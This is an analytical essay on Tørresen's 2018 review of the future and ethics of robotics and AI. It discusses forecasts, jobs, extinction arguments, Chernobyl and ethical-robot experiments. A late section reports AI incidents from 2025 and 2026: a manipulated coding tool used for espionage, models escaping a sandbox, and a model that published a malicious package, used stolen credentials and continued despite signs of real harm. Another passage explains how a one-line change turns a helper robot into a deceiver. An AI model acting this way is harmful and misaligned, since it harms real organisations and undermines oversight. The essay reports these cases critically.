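# Jim Tørresen's "A Review of Future and Ethical Perspectives of Robotics and AI" (2018)

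## The author, the review and its picture of the future

*A Review of Future and Ethical Perspectives of Robotics and AI* (2018) is a survey article by Jim Tørresen, a robotics professor at the University of Oslo. It discusses what robots and artificial intelligence (AI) may become and what their developers can do to prevent harm. The journal *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* received the manuscript on 5 April 2017, accepted it on 20 December and published it on 15 January 2018.

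Tørresen's background is in computer hardware. He earned a doctorate in computer architecture in Trondheim in 1996, designed hardware for telecommunications and aviation companies, and has worked in Oslo since 1999, according to ELLIIT's *Focus Period Halmstad University 2026*, a programme page from a Swedish research network. He also sits on Norway's national committee for research ethics in science and technology. His staff page, the University of Oslo's *Jim Tørresen*, lists his interests as robotics, programmable chips and algorithms inspired by biology. As of 2024, he led the group described in the University of Oslo's *Robotics and Intelligent Systems group* (2024).

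Tørresen starts the review by contrasting public concern about AI with the focus of most researchers in the field, who were busy getting their systems to work. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had warned publicly about AI in 2014 and 2015, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written a book about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Tørresen thinks each side could learn from the other. He reviews published work on the prospects of AI and on ways to reduce the risks. Because the field is so broad, he keeps mostly to work that matters to developers of robots and AI.

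The article opens with Jules Verne and dystopian films, then discusses how progress happens and how humanlike robots should be. It then turns to the dangers, from lost jobs to human extinction. Tørresen weighs misuse (harm done by people who use a working system for bad ends) against loss of control (harm done by a system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it). In the remaining sections, which are about remedies, he asks for inspectability, meaning that people can find out why a system acted as it did and correct it. He discusses robots that predict the effects of their possible actions by running an internal model, which simulates the robot and its surroundings. He also recommends what other researchers call an ethical black box, a device that records a robot's behaviour for investigators, like the flight recorder on an aircraft.

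The handling editor was Alan Winfield of the University of the West of England, a leading researcher in robot ethics. Winfield is an author of at least seven of the sixty-odd works Tørresen cites. Several of these would belong in any review of the subject, since Winfield's group ran some of the few ethics experiments on physical robots, and the journal prints the editor's name on the article. Still, Winfield was judging an account of his own work, which is relevant when reading the pages on internal models.

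### From course note to journal article

Much of the review's text comes from a course note, *Future Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, subtitled "What to expect and should we worry?" (Tørresen, 2014), which covers most of the same ground in much the same order. Tørresen reused whole paragraphs with light editing, including those on an imagined disaster in which trading programs and power plants cause each other to fail, a bank whose software refuses a loan, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and a list of recommendations for commercial robots. He had also written there, in almost the same words, that misuse is probably a far greater danger than technology getting out of control.

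Tørresen mainly added framing and literature to the earlier note, which ends with a reading list of five books. The 2018 review introduces the public warnings, Bostrom's superintelligence, a survey of expert forecasts, the reports on job losses, a passage on the loss of human skills, the robot experiments, most of the guidelines for designers and a closing discussion of robots that help elderly people at home. He had therefore settled his main verdicts by 2014, and the warnings and the survey did not change them.

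Unfortunately, Tørresen cut the 2014 note's story about Hugo de Garis, leaving only a citation in the journal article. De Garis, a researcher whom Tørresen visited near Kyoto in 1994, wanted to build a brain in hardware. The machine built for him used 72 programmable chips and was meant to simulate 75 million neurons and control a robot cat. The project ended without any demonstration of brain function, which Tørresen attributes to trouble with the custom machine and to learning methods that stopped working as the problem grew. The story is the best concrete evidence he gives anywhere for his view of what held AI back.

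### The basic terms

Tørresen roughly divides the technology into industrial robots, service robots and AI. Industrial robots are the arms that factories have used for decades, usually programmed in advance by a person. Service robots do useful tasks for people, partly or fully on their own, outside industrial automation. His examples from 2018 are hospital transport, lawn mowing and vacuum cleaning. He defines AI as software that lets technology adapt through learning, with the aim of sensing, reasoning and acting in the best possible way. This definition is narrower than most. Taken strictly, it excludes programs that follow rules written by a person, including the logic-based systems for ethical reasoning he discusses later.

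The article discusses two kinds of ethics. Roboethics is ethics for the people who design, make and use robots. Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines take ethics into account in their decisions. Tørresen also calls machine ethics "computer ethics", which is confusing because that name usually refers to the ethics of computing as a human activity. The reading list in the 2014 note includes a book on computing ethics in the usual sense, with codes and law in its subtitle.

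### How progress comes about

Tørresen writes that nobody can say where or when a breakthrough will come. Breakthroughs often arise at random, outside the big research programmes, and look unimportant at first. His example is Mosaic, an early graphical web browser that he tried as a student in 1993. It was slow, and he could not easily tell how large the web would become. He thinks the web grew because it was easy to use and because the internet could carry more and more traffic.

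AI lacked such a foundation. Splitting a hard problem into parts helps only to a limited extent, and the more complex the problem, the harder it is to generate a system to handle it. Extra computing power contributes little as long as nobody knows how to design the programs. Tørresen expected help from a better understanding of nature: how organisms develop, how many agents interact and how complexity arises. He mentions deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, in one sentence as an example of a step in the right direction.

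Tørresen does not want engineers to copy nature closely, though. Some researchers model biology to understand it, and their work on the ear contributed to cochlear implants, which give deaf people a sense of sound. Engineers, by contrast, borrow from biology whatever makes a system work better. Tørresen's example is flight. Early machines with flexible, birdlike wings failed. The Wright brothers succeeded after they learned from wind-tunnel tests how air pressure and wing shape work together, so they took a principle from birds at some level of abstraction. In the 2014 note he also wrote that engineers choose traditional methods if those give the best results, a rule he later dropped.

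About half of this has proved right. In June 2017, while the journal was considering the manuscript, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, and presented it as a better way to translate text. That fits Tørresen's picture of breakthroughs. He was also right that AI needed methods that scale. Language models are good because developers trained them on enormous amounts of data, as his Oslo colleague Kai Olav Ellefsen explains in the Norwegian news article *Fem grunner til at det ikke finnes virkelig intelligente roboter* ("Five reasons why there are no truly intelligent robots", Digi.no, 2026). But the progress came largely from putting far more data and computing power into neural networks, rather than from working out how complexity arises in nature, and computing power mattered much more than Tørresen suggested.

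Tørresen wrote that progress in AI would strongly affect how soon intelligent service robots appear. By June 2026 chatbots could solve difficult exam questions and carry out large programming tasks, while household robots struggled with what Ellefsen called unintelligent tasks. He was impressed by a robot that could empty a dishwasher. He mentions a half-joking standard for an intelligent robot, that it can make coffee in a hundred different homes.

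Ellefsen gives several explanations, none of which has much to do with how well machines reason. Mistakes in the physical world are expensive and sometimes deadly, as when a heavy robot falls on a child. There is also far less movement data than there was text for training language models, so test subjects perform tasks while covered in sensors. It is still unclear how many dishwashers a robot must encounter before it can handle any dishwasher. Retraining on new data can also make a system lose abilities, with no warning about which ones. Another difficulty, he says, is that in nature the body, the learning and the environment develop together. Tørresen makes a similar point in the review, where he remarks that a robot's body stays fixed once it leaves the factory and hopes that 3D printing will let robots change shape in use.

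The link between better AI and better home robots has turned out weaker than Tørresen's account suggests. He was more cautious about when care robots would arrive. He did not expect a quick transition, and he told the elderly of 2018 that they need not worry about being cared for by machines, which he thought more likely to happen to people his own age and younger. Still, the Norwegian company 1X has launched a home robot in the United States, where the rules are simpler according to Ellefsen. The company made it light and padded so that it should not kill anyone if it tips over.

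### Robots that resemble people

Tørresen next asks whether people would want human-like robots, and introduces the uncanny valley hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people enjoy having a robot around more as it becomes more human-like, up to a point. When it is very similar to a human but still slightly wrong, their pleasure drops abruptly (the "valley") and the robot seems monstrous. With still greater likeness the pleasure returns, because the jarring mix of realistic and unrealistic features fades.

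The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the idea of the uncanny valley in 1970; Tørresen instead cites a 2006 paper by Karl MacDorman and Hiroshi Ishiguro, and gives no measurements of the effect. The idea matters little to his argument, since he concludes that a robot's looks are less important than whether it does its tasks well and is easy to communicate with and train. His remarks on dignity are more interesting. He writes that people dislike being a burden and value handling their key needs themselves, so for some tasks many would rather have help from a machine than from a person. He still wants technology to support human contact, and suggests that self-driving cars could help old people get out and see others.

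Tørresen is firmer about minds. He expects that robots will perceive, reason, decide and learn, and that they may become very good at mimicking human consciousness but will not have it. Chella and Manzotti (2011), in *Artificial Consciousness*, credit the roboticist Owen Holland with separating weak artificial consciousness, where a machine behaves as if it were conscious, from strong artificial consciousness, where it really has feelings. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, still treats the distinction as key terminology. In these terms, Tørresen expects the weak kind and doubts that the strong kind will come anytime soon.

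Tørresen says that artificial consciousness seems unlikely in the near future, judging by current AI. He supports this by arguing that consciousness can only arise and exist in biological matter, which is a much bigger claim. If it were true, no silicon computer would ever be conscious, and a prediction about the near future would be unnecessary. He made the biological claim without a source in the 2014 note. The 2018 review cites three, by Riccardo Manzotti and Vincenzo Tagliasco, by Gerald Edelman and colleagues, and by Brian Earl, but they do not support the claim.

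Edelman, Gally and Baars (2011), in *Biology of Consciousness*, come close to the opposite view. They connect two theories of how brains produce conscious experience and offer what they call a strictly biological account of it. That description may be why Tørresen chose the paper. But explaining how brains produce consciousness does not imply that nothing else can, and the three researchers suggest there is now enough evidence to consider designing and building "a conscious artifact".

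Earl (2014), in *The biological function of consciousness*, asks instead what consciousness is for. He answers that it supplies the input to a brain mechanism that plans and makes decisions when automatic responses are inadequate. He comes closest to supporting Tørresen when he calls consciousness a function of living organisms, one he thinks cannot exist without the neural structure that produces it. But Earl is writing about how consciousness evolved in animals, and his central thesis, that consciousness consists solely of information, would if anything make a conscious machine easier to imagine.

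Manzotti's chapter with Antonio Chella lists the 2008 paper that Tørresen cites among works by researchers who were reconsidering whether a machine could be conscious. Chella and Manzotti grant that some unknown physical constraint might rule out consciousness in anything without DNA and an evolutionary history. But they see no strong reason to think machine consciousness is impossible, and they describe the view that only brains are conscious as "biological chauvinism" that could be too narrow. They also object to the idea of perfect mimicry. Natural selection gave humans real experience, and they doubt that engineers could get all the same advantages without it. If they are right, a good enough imitation might need real experience too, though they admit that nobody knows.

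None of this shows that the biological view is wrong. In the forthcoming article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth treats the possibility of conscious AI as an open question. Tørresen could have defended his modest claim about timing by pointing to the AI of 2018, but his stronger claim needed better sources than he found.

### The expert survey

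The only dated forecast in the review comes from a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller. They invited 549 people, including researchers in the field and highly cited experts, and 170 replied. The questions were about high-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that it would exist by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that, and put the chance that the development turns out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three.

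Tørresen introduces Müller and Bostrom's survey as a response to the recent warnings about AI, but they sent out their questions in 2012 and 2013, before Hawking, Musk and Gates gave those warnings, and published the results in 2016. He also does not mention the response rate of 31%. People who take advanced AI seriously are probably more willing to answer a questionnaire about it, so the replies may lean towards early dates and large effects, but it is hard to say by how much.

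Tørresen cautions that the figures are no guarantee because experts are often wrong in their forecasts, and he cites *Expert Political Judgment* by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The warning is sensible, although Tetlock's evidence is about politics. Forecasts can also be wrong by being too late or too mild, but Tørresen uses the warning only to play the numbers down. He does not return to the one-in-three figure when he discusses extinction.

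The survey's middle dates are more than a decade away, so nobody can check them yet, but the gap Ellefsen describes shows a weakness in the question. "Most human professions" covers programmers and translators as well as nurses, cooks and plumbers, and Müller and Bostrom asked for a single date for all of them. A machine that could do nearly every desk job but hardly any manual ones might or might not meet that description, depending on how one counts professions.

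## The dangers it names, from lost jobs to extinction

*A Review of Future and Ethical Perspectives of Robotics and AI* lists five dangers. Two concern work. People may lose their jobs, and those who keep them may end up working all day. The other three, which Tørresen calls technology risks, are the loss of human skills, destructive uses of AI and human extinction. He discusses hacked home robots later, among the guidelines for developers.

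### Jobs, and who gains from automation

Tørresen is not very worried about unemployment. He writes that people have feared automation for decades, but that experience shows computers and automation create far more jobs than they destroy, citing a 2016 article in *The Economist*. He adds that robots make production cheaper in high-cost countries, so companies there have less reason to move work abroad. But he also cites two 2016 reports that predicted a net loss of jobs in the near future, one by Klaus Schwab and Richard Samans for the World Economic Forum and one by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne for the Oxford Martin School and the bank Citi. He also mentions that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distrust such predictions, but he doesn't explain why, and he gives the reader no basis for choosing among these views.

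Experience is also a limited guide because earlier machines took over only some tasks, and people moved to others. The high-level machine intelligence that Müller and Bostrom asked about could do most of the other work too. If it is also cheap, it is unclear what displaced workers would move to, and we can't tell from the history of looms and spreadsheets. Even if total employment grows, particular groups can suffer heavy losses, such as people starting out in an occupation whose work software does well.

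Tørresen worries more about who gains. If there is less work, the benefits could go to a small elite, and states that fund social security by taxing labour would lose income. He mentions two proposals, a universal basic income, which he takes from Martin Ford's book *Rise of the Robots*, and a tax on robots, which the European Parliament considered and rejected in 2017. He does not compare them, but a country might well need both, since a robot tax raises money and a basic income spends it. In an undated interview with the Norwegian site Innomag, he said that many people would need to work less in future, and that unemployment would depend on how societies share out the remaining work.

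Automation has not yet shortened the working day as people expected. Mobile phones and broadband let people work around the clock, and competition makes many of them do so. Tørresen hopes that automated agents will eventually take over some tasks and give people their free time back, though he thinks life could become dull if machines did everything.

### Skills, weapons, surveillance and robots at home

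As machines make things faster and more accurately than people, and computers advise on everything else, people have less need to train their memory, reasoning and judgment. Tørresen fears that they would then struggle to take over when the technology fails, and he wants societies to keep training people to judge automatic decisions for themselves. In the interview, he counts it as an advantage that technology lets people do jobs with less competence and skill. Both views of this declining need for skill are reasonable, but the decline matters for the rest of the review because several of his safeguards rely on a person who can step in.

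Tørresen notes that people still controlled most military drones remotely, and he expected AI to take over more of the work. Military robots can save soldiers' lives, but they can also kill civilians by miscalculation. He cites researchers who worry about lethal autonomous weapons, as well as the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues, who argue that such weapons could behave better than human soldiers if their programmers made sure they never broke the laws of war. Tørresen himself thinks too much autonomy increases the risk of misuse. His entry on destructive uses also covers loss of control, because a drone that kills civilians by miscalculation is out of control rather than misused.

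He also describes how someone could track a person by combining networked cameras with the location of the person's phone. Tørresen thinks the technology nearly exists for the kind of dictatorship George Orwell imagined in *1984*, which watches and listens to everyone. He writes that few people fear such use in "our democratic societies", but he mentions Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures as a sign that governments may end up monitoring innocent people. He doesn't discuss countries that are not democracies, where the danger is greatest.

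A home robot could injure someone by accident. Intruders could also put recordings from its cameras and microphones on the internet. Burglars could send their own robot to steal from a home or reprogram the one already there. Tørresen thinks people will not want robots around them unless they are sure that the sensor data stays inside the robot. This demanding condition would exclude any robot that sends recordings to a company's servers for processing.

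### A disaster that nobody intended

The most detailed disaster scenario in the review comes from *Moral Machines*, a 2009 book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. Automated trading programs help push the oil price artificially high. A program that controls electricity production then switches from oil to coal to keep electricity prices from rising. The coal plants cannot sustain full output and eventually explode. The explosions cause a huge power cut, which triggers terror alarms at the nearest international airport, and arriving aircraft collide in the chaos.

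Tørresen's explanation is that people programmed these systems separately. He concludes that their control mechanisms need to interact, and that the systems should also limit their own behaviour automatically and alert human operators when conditions require review.

Wallach and Allen predicted in their book that a computer acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophic incident within a few years. Beavers quotes the prediction in *Moral Machines*, a review of the book for the magazine *Philosophy Now*. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach thought that systems that run power grids, financial networks or weapons were the most likely to harm many people. In August 2012, Wallach and Allen posted a news story on their blog about a trading program that had flooded the US stock market with millions of trades one morning.

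The main real example in *Moral Machines* makes the remedy look harder than Tørresen suggests. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, control systems at power plants started shutdown procedures during the 2003 US blackout and left people almost no time to intervene. A shutdown procedure is an automatic limit of the kind Tørresen recommends. Limits that make sense for each plant can therefore do damage across a network, and an alert is useful only if the operator has time to act on it. The review adds that many systems are not under such time pressure. Companies whose software collects personal data from the web, for example, cannot use speed as an excuse for avoiding human oversight.

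The coal plant story is about loss of control, and it doesn't require anyone to misuse the technology. The trading programs may be "unethical", but no one wants the plants to explode. Tørresen goes on to call loss of control a much smaller danger than misuse.

### The extinction argument

Near the start, Tørresen quotes one-sentence public warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates, and only Hawking's includes a reason. Hawking told the BBC that AI would supersede humans, who could not compete because biological evolution is slow. Musk called AI our "biggest existential threat" at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Gates wrote on Reddit that he was among those concerned about superintelligence.

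Tørresen responds to them later, mostly under a heading that asks whether successful AI can lead to human extinction. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Technology has not so far caused a global catastrophe.
2. Nuclear power plants have got out of control, but the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 came from human and mechanical failure, not from failed control systems.
3. Misuse is probably a far greater danger than technology getting out of control.
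4. Present systems are a long way from the worst scenarios in books and films, though there is reason to be alert.

He never states a conclusion. The implied one is that developers should worry about bad people much more than about bad machines.

A record without catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If technology had a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe each year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2018 without one would be 0.96<sup>73</sup>, or about 5%, so the record is decent evidence against a risk that large. But if the risk were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for those 73 years would be 48%, so the record can hardly rule that risk out. Over a century, a 1% annual risk adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe.

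This calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same. Superintelligence did not exist in any of those years, so the record contains no evidence about how dangerous it would be. The record also can't include human extinction, because anyone looking back at it must have survived. It does suggest that people often repair technologies after things go wrong, but they couldn't do so after an extinction.

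### What happened at Chernobyl

Tørresen writes that the Chernobyl reactor exploded because too many control rods had been removed during an experiment. He cites no source, and he places the plant in Russia rather than Ukraine. His explanation resembles the one Soviet experts gave in 1986, which put almost all the blame on the operators. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that account plausible at the time, but its 1992 report, *The Chernobyl Accident*, put much more weight on the reactor's design.

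One design problem was a feedback loop. In the reactor's state at the time, more steam in the cooling water raised the power, which produced more steam. Another problem was the safety rods, which operators insert to stop the reactor. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod began to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of the core and sped up the chain reaction there. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. The IAEA group says nobody knows for certain what started the power surge, but that inserting the rods was probably a decisive factor.

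The operators also had poor information. A computer about 50 metres from the control console calculated how much margin the control rods gave them, and each calculation took 10 to 15 minutes.

The group still faults the operators, who withdrew almost all the rods and changed the test procedure on the spot. Tørresen is right that people made serious mistakes, but wrong to rule out the control systems, since the safety rods probably did the opposite of what the operators needed. It would not help his case much to reply that the rods moved as their designers intended and so did not fail, because the people who warn about AI are worried about machines that work as built and still do harm.

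Fukushima fits his description better. An earthquake and tsunami led to the failure of the cooling pumps, and the reactors melted.

Chernobyl also shows that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. No reactor of this type had caused a catastrophe before 1986, but an accident at a Leningrad plant in 1975 had pointed to the feedback problem, and observations at the Ignalina plant in 1983 had revealed the fault in the rods, which nobody corrected. Anyone assessing these reactors' safety in 1985 would have learned much more from those two events than from the absence of disasters.

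### A danger without malice

The nuclear comparison works for fast feedback, poor instruments, ignored warnings, and a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. It works less well for systems that pursue goals, because a reactor does not look for ways around an obstacle. Tørresen concludes from the accidents that designers should prevent human errors and predict mechanical failures, but neither measure would catch a system that works perfectly and pursues a badly chosen goal.

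The philosopher Nicholas Agar summarises Nick Bostrom's argument about superintelligence before criticising it in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016). An AI with roughly human abilities could improve itself, and each improvement would make it better at making the next, so a superintelligence might soon follow. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. It could also satisfy a harmless-sounding goal in a terrible way, for example by paralysing people's faces into permanent grins after being told to make them smile. Whatever its goal, more resources would help, and humans would be both a possible threat and a source of material. Agar compares this to people spraying ants in the kitchen without hating them.

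Tørresen asks instead whether robots might understand that they are superior to humans and "try to enslave us". This question is about pride and domination, so even a firm no would not address Bostrom's argument. Tørresen hardly answers the question. He says that the worst scenarios are still far off, then turns to accidental injuries and hacked sensors. His belief that machines will lack consciousness does not address Bostrom's argument either, because a program can pursue a goal without feeling anything.

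Agar's argument supports Tørresen's calm better than the comparison with nuclear power does. He agrees that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, but thinks it is rational to expect a solution. He compares the problem to building longer-range batteries for electric cars, where engineers know roughly how to proceed, and contrasts it with fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous, where they have no idea. Agar also expects machines to gain the ability to plan and act only gradually. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name the city of Christchurch, but it could not plan a trip there. Agar thinks this gradual progress gives people ample protection.

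That confidence is reasonable for a battery engineer, because a failed battery only strands a car and the engineer can try again. With superintelligence, the solution has to come before the technology, and Agar's comparison gives little reason to expect that it will.

Tørresen was right in 2018 that existing systems were far from the film scenarios. But that offers little reassurance if, as he also believes, nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come.

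### Misuse and loss of control since 2025

Tørresen gives only some of the good arguments for putting misuse first. Misuse requires only a working tool and a person with bad intentions, not a breakthrough. Engineers can test for many accidents in advance, but attackers look for whatever the engineers forgot. Tørresen's example is the Melissa virus, which spread by email in 1999 and overloaded the mail systems of companies such as Intel and Microsoft.

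A much stronger example came in November 2025, with *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a passage that a user quoted on the forum Hacker News, the company says with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to break into about thirty targets around the world. A few of the attempts succeeded.

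Evidence of loss of control emerged in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. This led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which described three cases in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and a much fuller assessment.

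In all four cases, the models were doing a hacking exercise in which they had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional target's machine. The instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account at PyPI, the public repository from which most users of the Python programming language install software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

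Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran it from various points with edited evidence and found that stronger signs of a real environment did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped on its own once it realised its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so one could blame the people who left the connection open. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. The IAEA group changed its view of Chernobyl in much the same way, first blaming the people who ran the test and later looking harder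 at the reactor.

A British case makes it harder to blame everything on a bad connection. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

These incidents fall far short of extinction. In its September assessment, Anthropic found no concealment, no cooperation between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. But the incidents support the part of Bostrom's argument that Tørresen overlooks, because the models did harm without malice, while carrying out a task people had given them.

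The evidence for Agar's optimism is mixed. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem. One type of monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it treated the model's written claim that the environment was simulated as true.

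Tørresen was right to take misuse seriously, and it may still cause more day-to-day harm. But the evidence does not justify "far greater", especially under a heading about extinction, because we can learn very little about that risk from the number of email viruses. The two dangers also overlap, since a model that ignores signs of real harm is useful to a spy.

In the Innomag interview, Tørresen calls himself "more optimistic than pessimistic" about the long-term future of AI, because AI lets technology adapt to its users. His optimism depends on people protecting systems against misuse and not being too quick to take humans out of the loop where autonomous systems interact. When asked about the biggest ethical issues facing roboticists, he talks about how much autonomy to give machines and does not mention misuse.

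## Ethical machines and rules for designers

To address these dangers, Tørresen argues that engineers should practice roboethics by thinking ahead about the ethical problems their systems may cause, which includes preventing misuse and letting people inspect how the systems work. He also calls for machine ethics, in which increasingly autonomous systems weigh the ethics of their own actions so that they are less likely to behave in unwanted ways.

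### Logic, examples and simulation

*A Review of Future and Ethical Perspectives of Robotics and AI* describes three approaches to machine ethics from the book *Moral Machines*. Programmers can write ethical rules in formal logic and have the machine check its actions against them, train the machine on examples of ethical and unethical behaviour, or simulate what happens under different ethical strategies. Tørresen expects future systems to combine programmed rules with learning.

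Logic is attractive because people can prove things about it. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, describe a robot that guards a prisoner of war and must decide whether to hit back when attacked. Its rules state which actions are forbidden, permitted or obligatory, and its makers can verify them formally. Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, including this one, all in laboratories.

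### The medication robot

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson used examples instead. *Robot Be Good* (2010) describes a small humanoid robot, a Nao, that reminds a patient to take medicine. It has to balance three duties: ensuring that the patient benefits from the medicine, preventing harm from missed doses, and respecting the patient's autonomy. Reminding the patient too often violates autonomy, and so does reporting a refusal too soon.

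The Andersons gave a learning algorithm a set of cases in which people had already settled on the right decision. The algorithm derived the general principle that the robot should challenge a patient's refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. They then programmed this principle into the robot, so the robot does not keep learning while it works.

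An overseer, typically a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to occur, along with the same figures for the benefit. The robot uses these to calculate how well it is meeting each duty, and the results change over time. It reminds the patient once reminding ranks higher than waiting under the principle. It emails the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

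The doctor therefore makes the hardest judgment, which is how bad a missed dose would be. The Andersons see the narrow task as an advantage because ethicists agree about most particular cases, even without an agreed general theory, but they think machines should not decide on their own where ethicists disagree. Winfield and colleagues report that in a later test of the Andersons' method, five ethicists agreed with the machine's choices 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of case. The most disputed type was about whether to accept a patient's treatment decision, which is roughly what the medication robot decides.

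### The robot and the hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, used simulation. Their arena measured 220 by 180 cm and contained a virtual hole 60 cm square. A small wheeled robot, A, could detect the hole. A second robot, H, stood in for a human and could not. Every half second, the system went through these steps:

1. Overhead cameras supply the positions and headings of both robots.
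2. A's internal model, which runs on a laptop, tries out about 30 possible moves. For each one it predicts what will happen to both robots over the next ten seconds.
3. The software scores how dangerous each outcome is for A and for H.
4. If H is equally safe whatever A does, A chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for H.

The number of moves the simulator can test depends on computing speed. It ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, enough for 30 ten-second predictions.

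The paper illustrates the rule with a robot, a person walking towards a hole, and danger scores from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot goes ahead and right and bumps into the person, because every other move lets the person fall in.

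In the first trial, A was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, H headed for the hole, and A always moved into its path, so H's collision avoidance made H turn away. In the third, two robots headed for the hole at the same time. A saved at least one of them in about 58% of the 33 runs, both in 9%, and neither in 14 runs.

A failed in those runs because its rule gave it no reason to prefer one robot to the other, so it tried to help both and ran out of time. It succeeded only when small differences in starting position or timing happened to make one danger show up first. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, describes one failure as "really great dithering". The team could have added a rule for breaking ties but chose not to, because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one.

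Tørresen leaves out this third trial, which is surprising because Winfield edited the review. It is the most informative of the three, because it shows that a robot can have a rule for protecting people and still protect nobody. The team was careful not to claim that A was ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept. A also relied on the cameras to locate everyone, whereas a care robot would have to work out for itself that someone was in danger.

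### Asimov's laws in the laboratory

Isaac Asimov published his three laws of robotics in a 1942 story. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let a human come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other laws. Tørresen notes that later writers found such simple rules inadequate. The Andersons point to a story by Asimov himself, in which bullies order a robot to take itself apart. The robot has to obey, and it cannot resist without hurting them.

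In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) used Asimov's laws as a convenient test. They added an "ethical layer" to a Nao robot, with one module that simulates possible actions and another that evaluates the results. A second Nao played the human. The researchers designated one of the two tables in the arena as dangerous.

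The layer scores safety between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(d − 0.25)</sup>), where *d* is the predicted final distance from the dangerous table in metres. If the human's score is 0.75 or less (a distance of up to about 36 cm), only the human's safety counts. Above 0.75, the layer factors in the robot's own safety and any order it has received.

Four experiments tested the ranking of the laws. Left to itself, the robot avoided the dangerous table, but it went there when ordered to. When the "human" walked towards danger, the robot stepped in, though this took it closer to the danger than the human got. In the last experiment, the robot had an order to go to the safe table while the human walked towards the dangerous one, and it stopped the human before carrying out the order.

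This is a neat demonstration, but it took place under very easy conditions. The human walked in a straight line at less than half the robot's speed and always stopped when the robot came near. The obedience experiment is also less reassuring than it looks, because a robot that walks into danger on command will do so for anyone whose commands it accepts.

### How to turn a helper into a cheat

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield raised the best objection to their own earlier work. One Nao robot again played a human, who had to choose between two response buttons. The other Nao had the correct answer. It predicted which button the human was heading for and, if the choice was wrong, waved its arms to point out the right one.

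They then changed the single line of code that calculates how desirable an outcome is. One change made the robot compete by going to the correct button itself and sometimes blocking the human. Another, which only put a minus sign in front of the value for the human, made the robot aggressive, and it pointed the human to the wrong button without gaining anything.

Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers, users who choose bad settings and, above all, hackers. Encryption would help. A robot could also check its rules against a secure server and turn off its ethical layer if the check fails, but neither measure would stop a determined attacker. They conclude that there are serious doubts about building ethical decisions into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

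I think the weakness they describe is real but supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Much of the danger comes from the robot's ability to predict what people will do, and a useful care robot needs that ability with or without an ethical layer. Removing the layer would still take away a convenient target, since an attacker who controls a few explicit rules controls everything that depends on them. For Tørresen's review, the result means that machine ethics cannot be a defence against misuse and must itself be defended against it.

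### Robots run by language models

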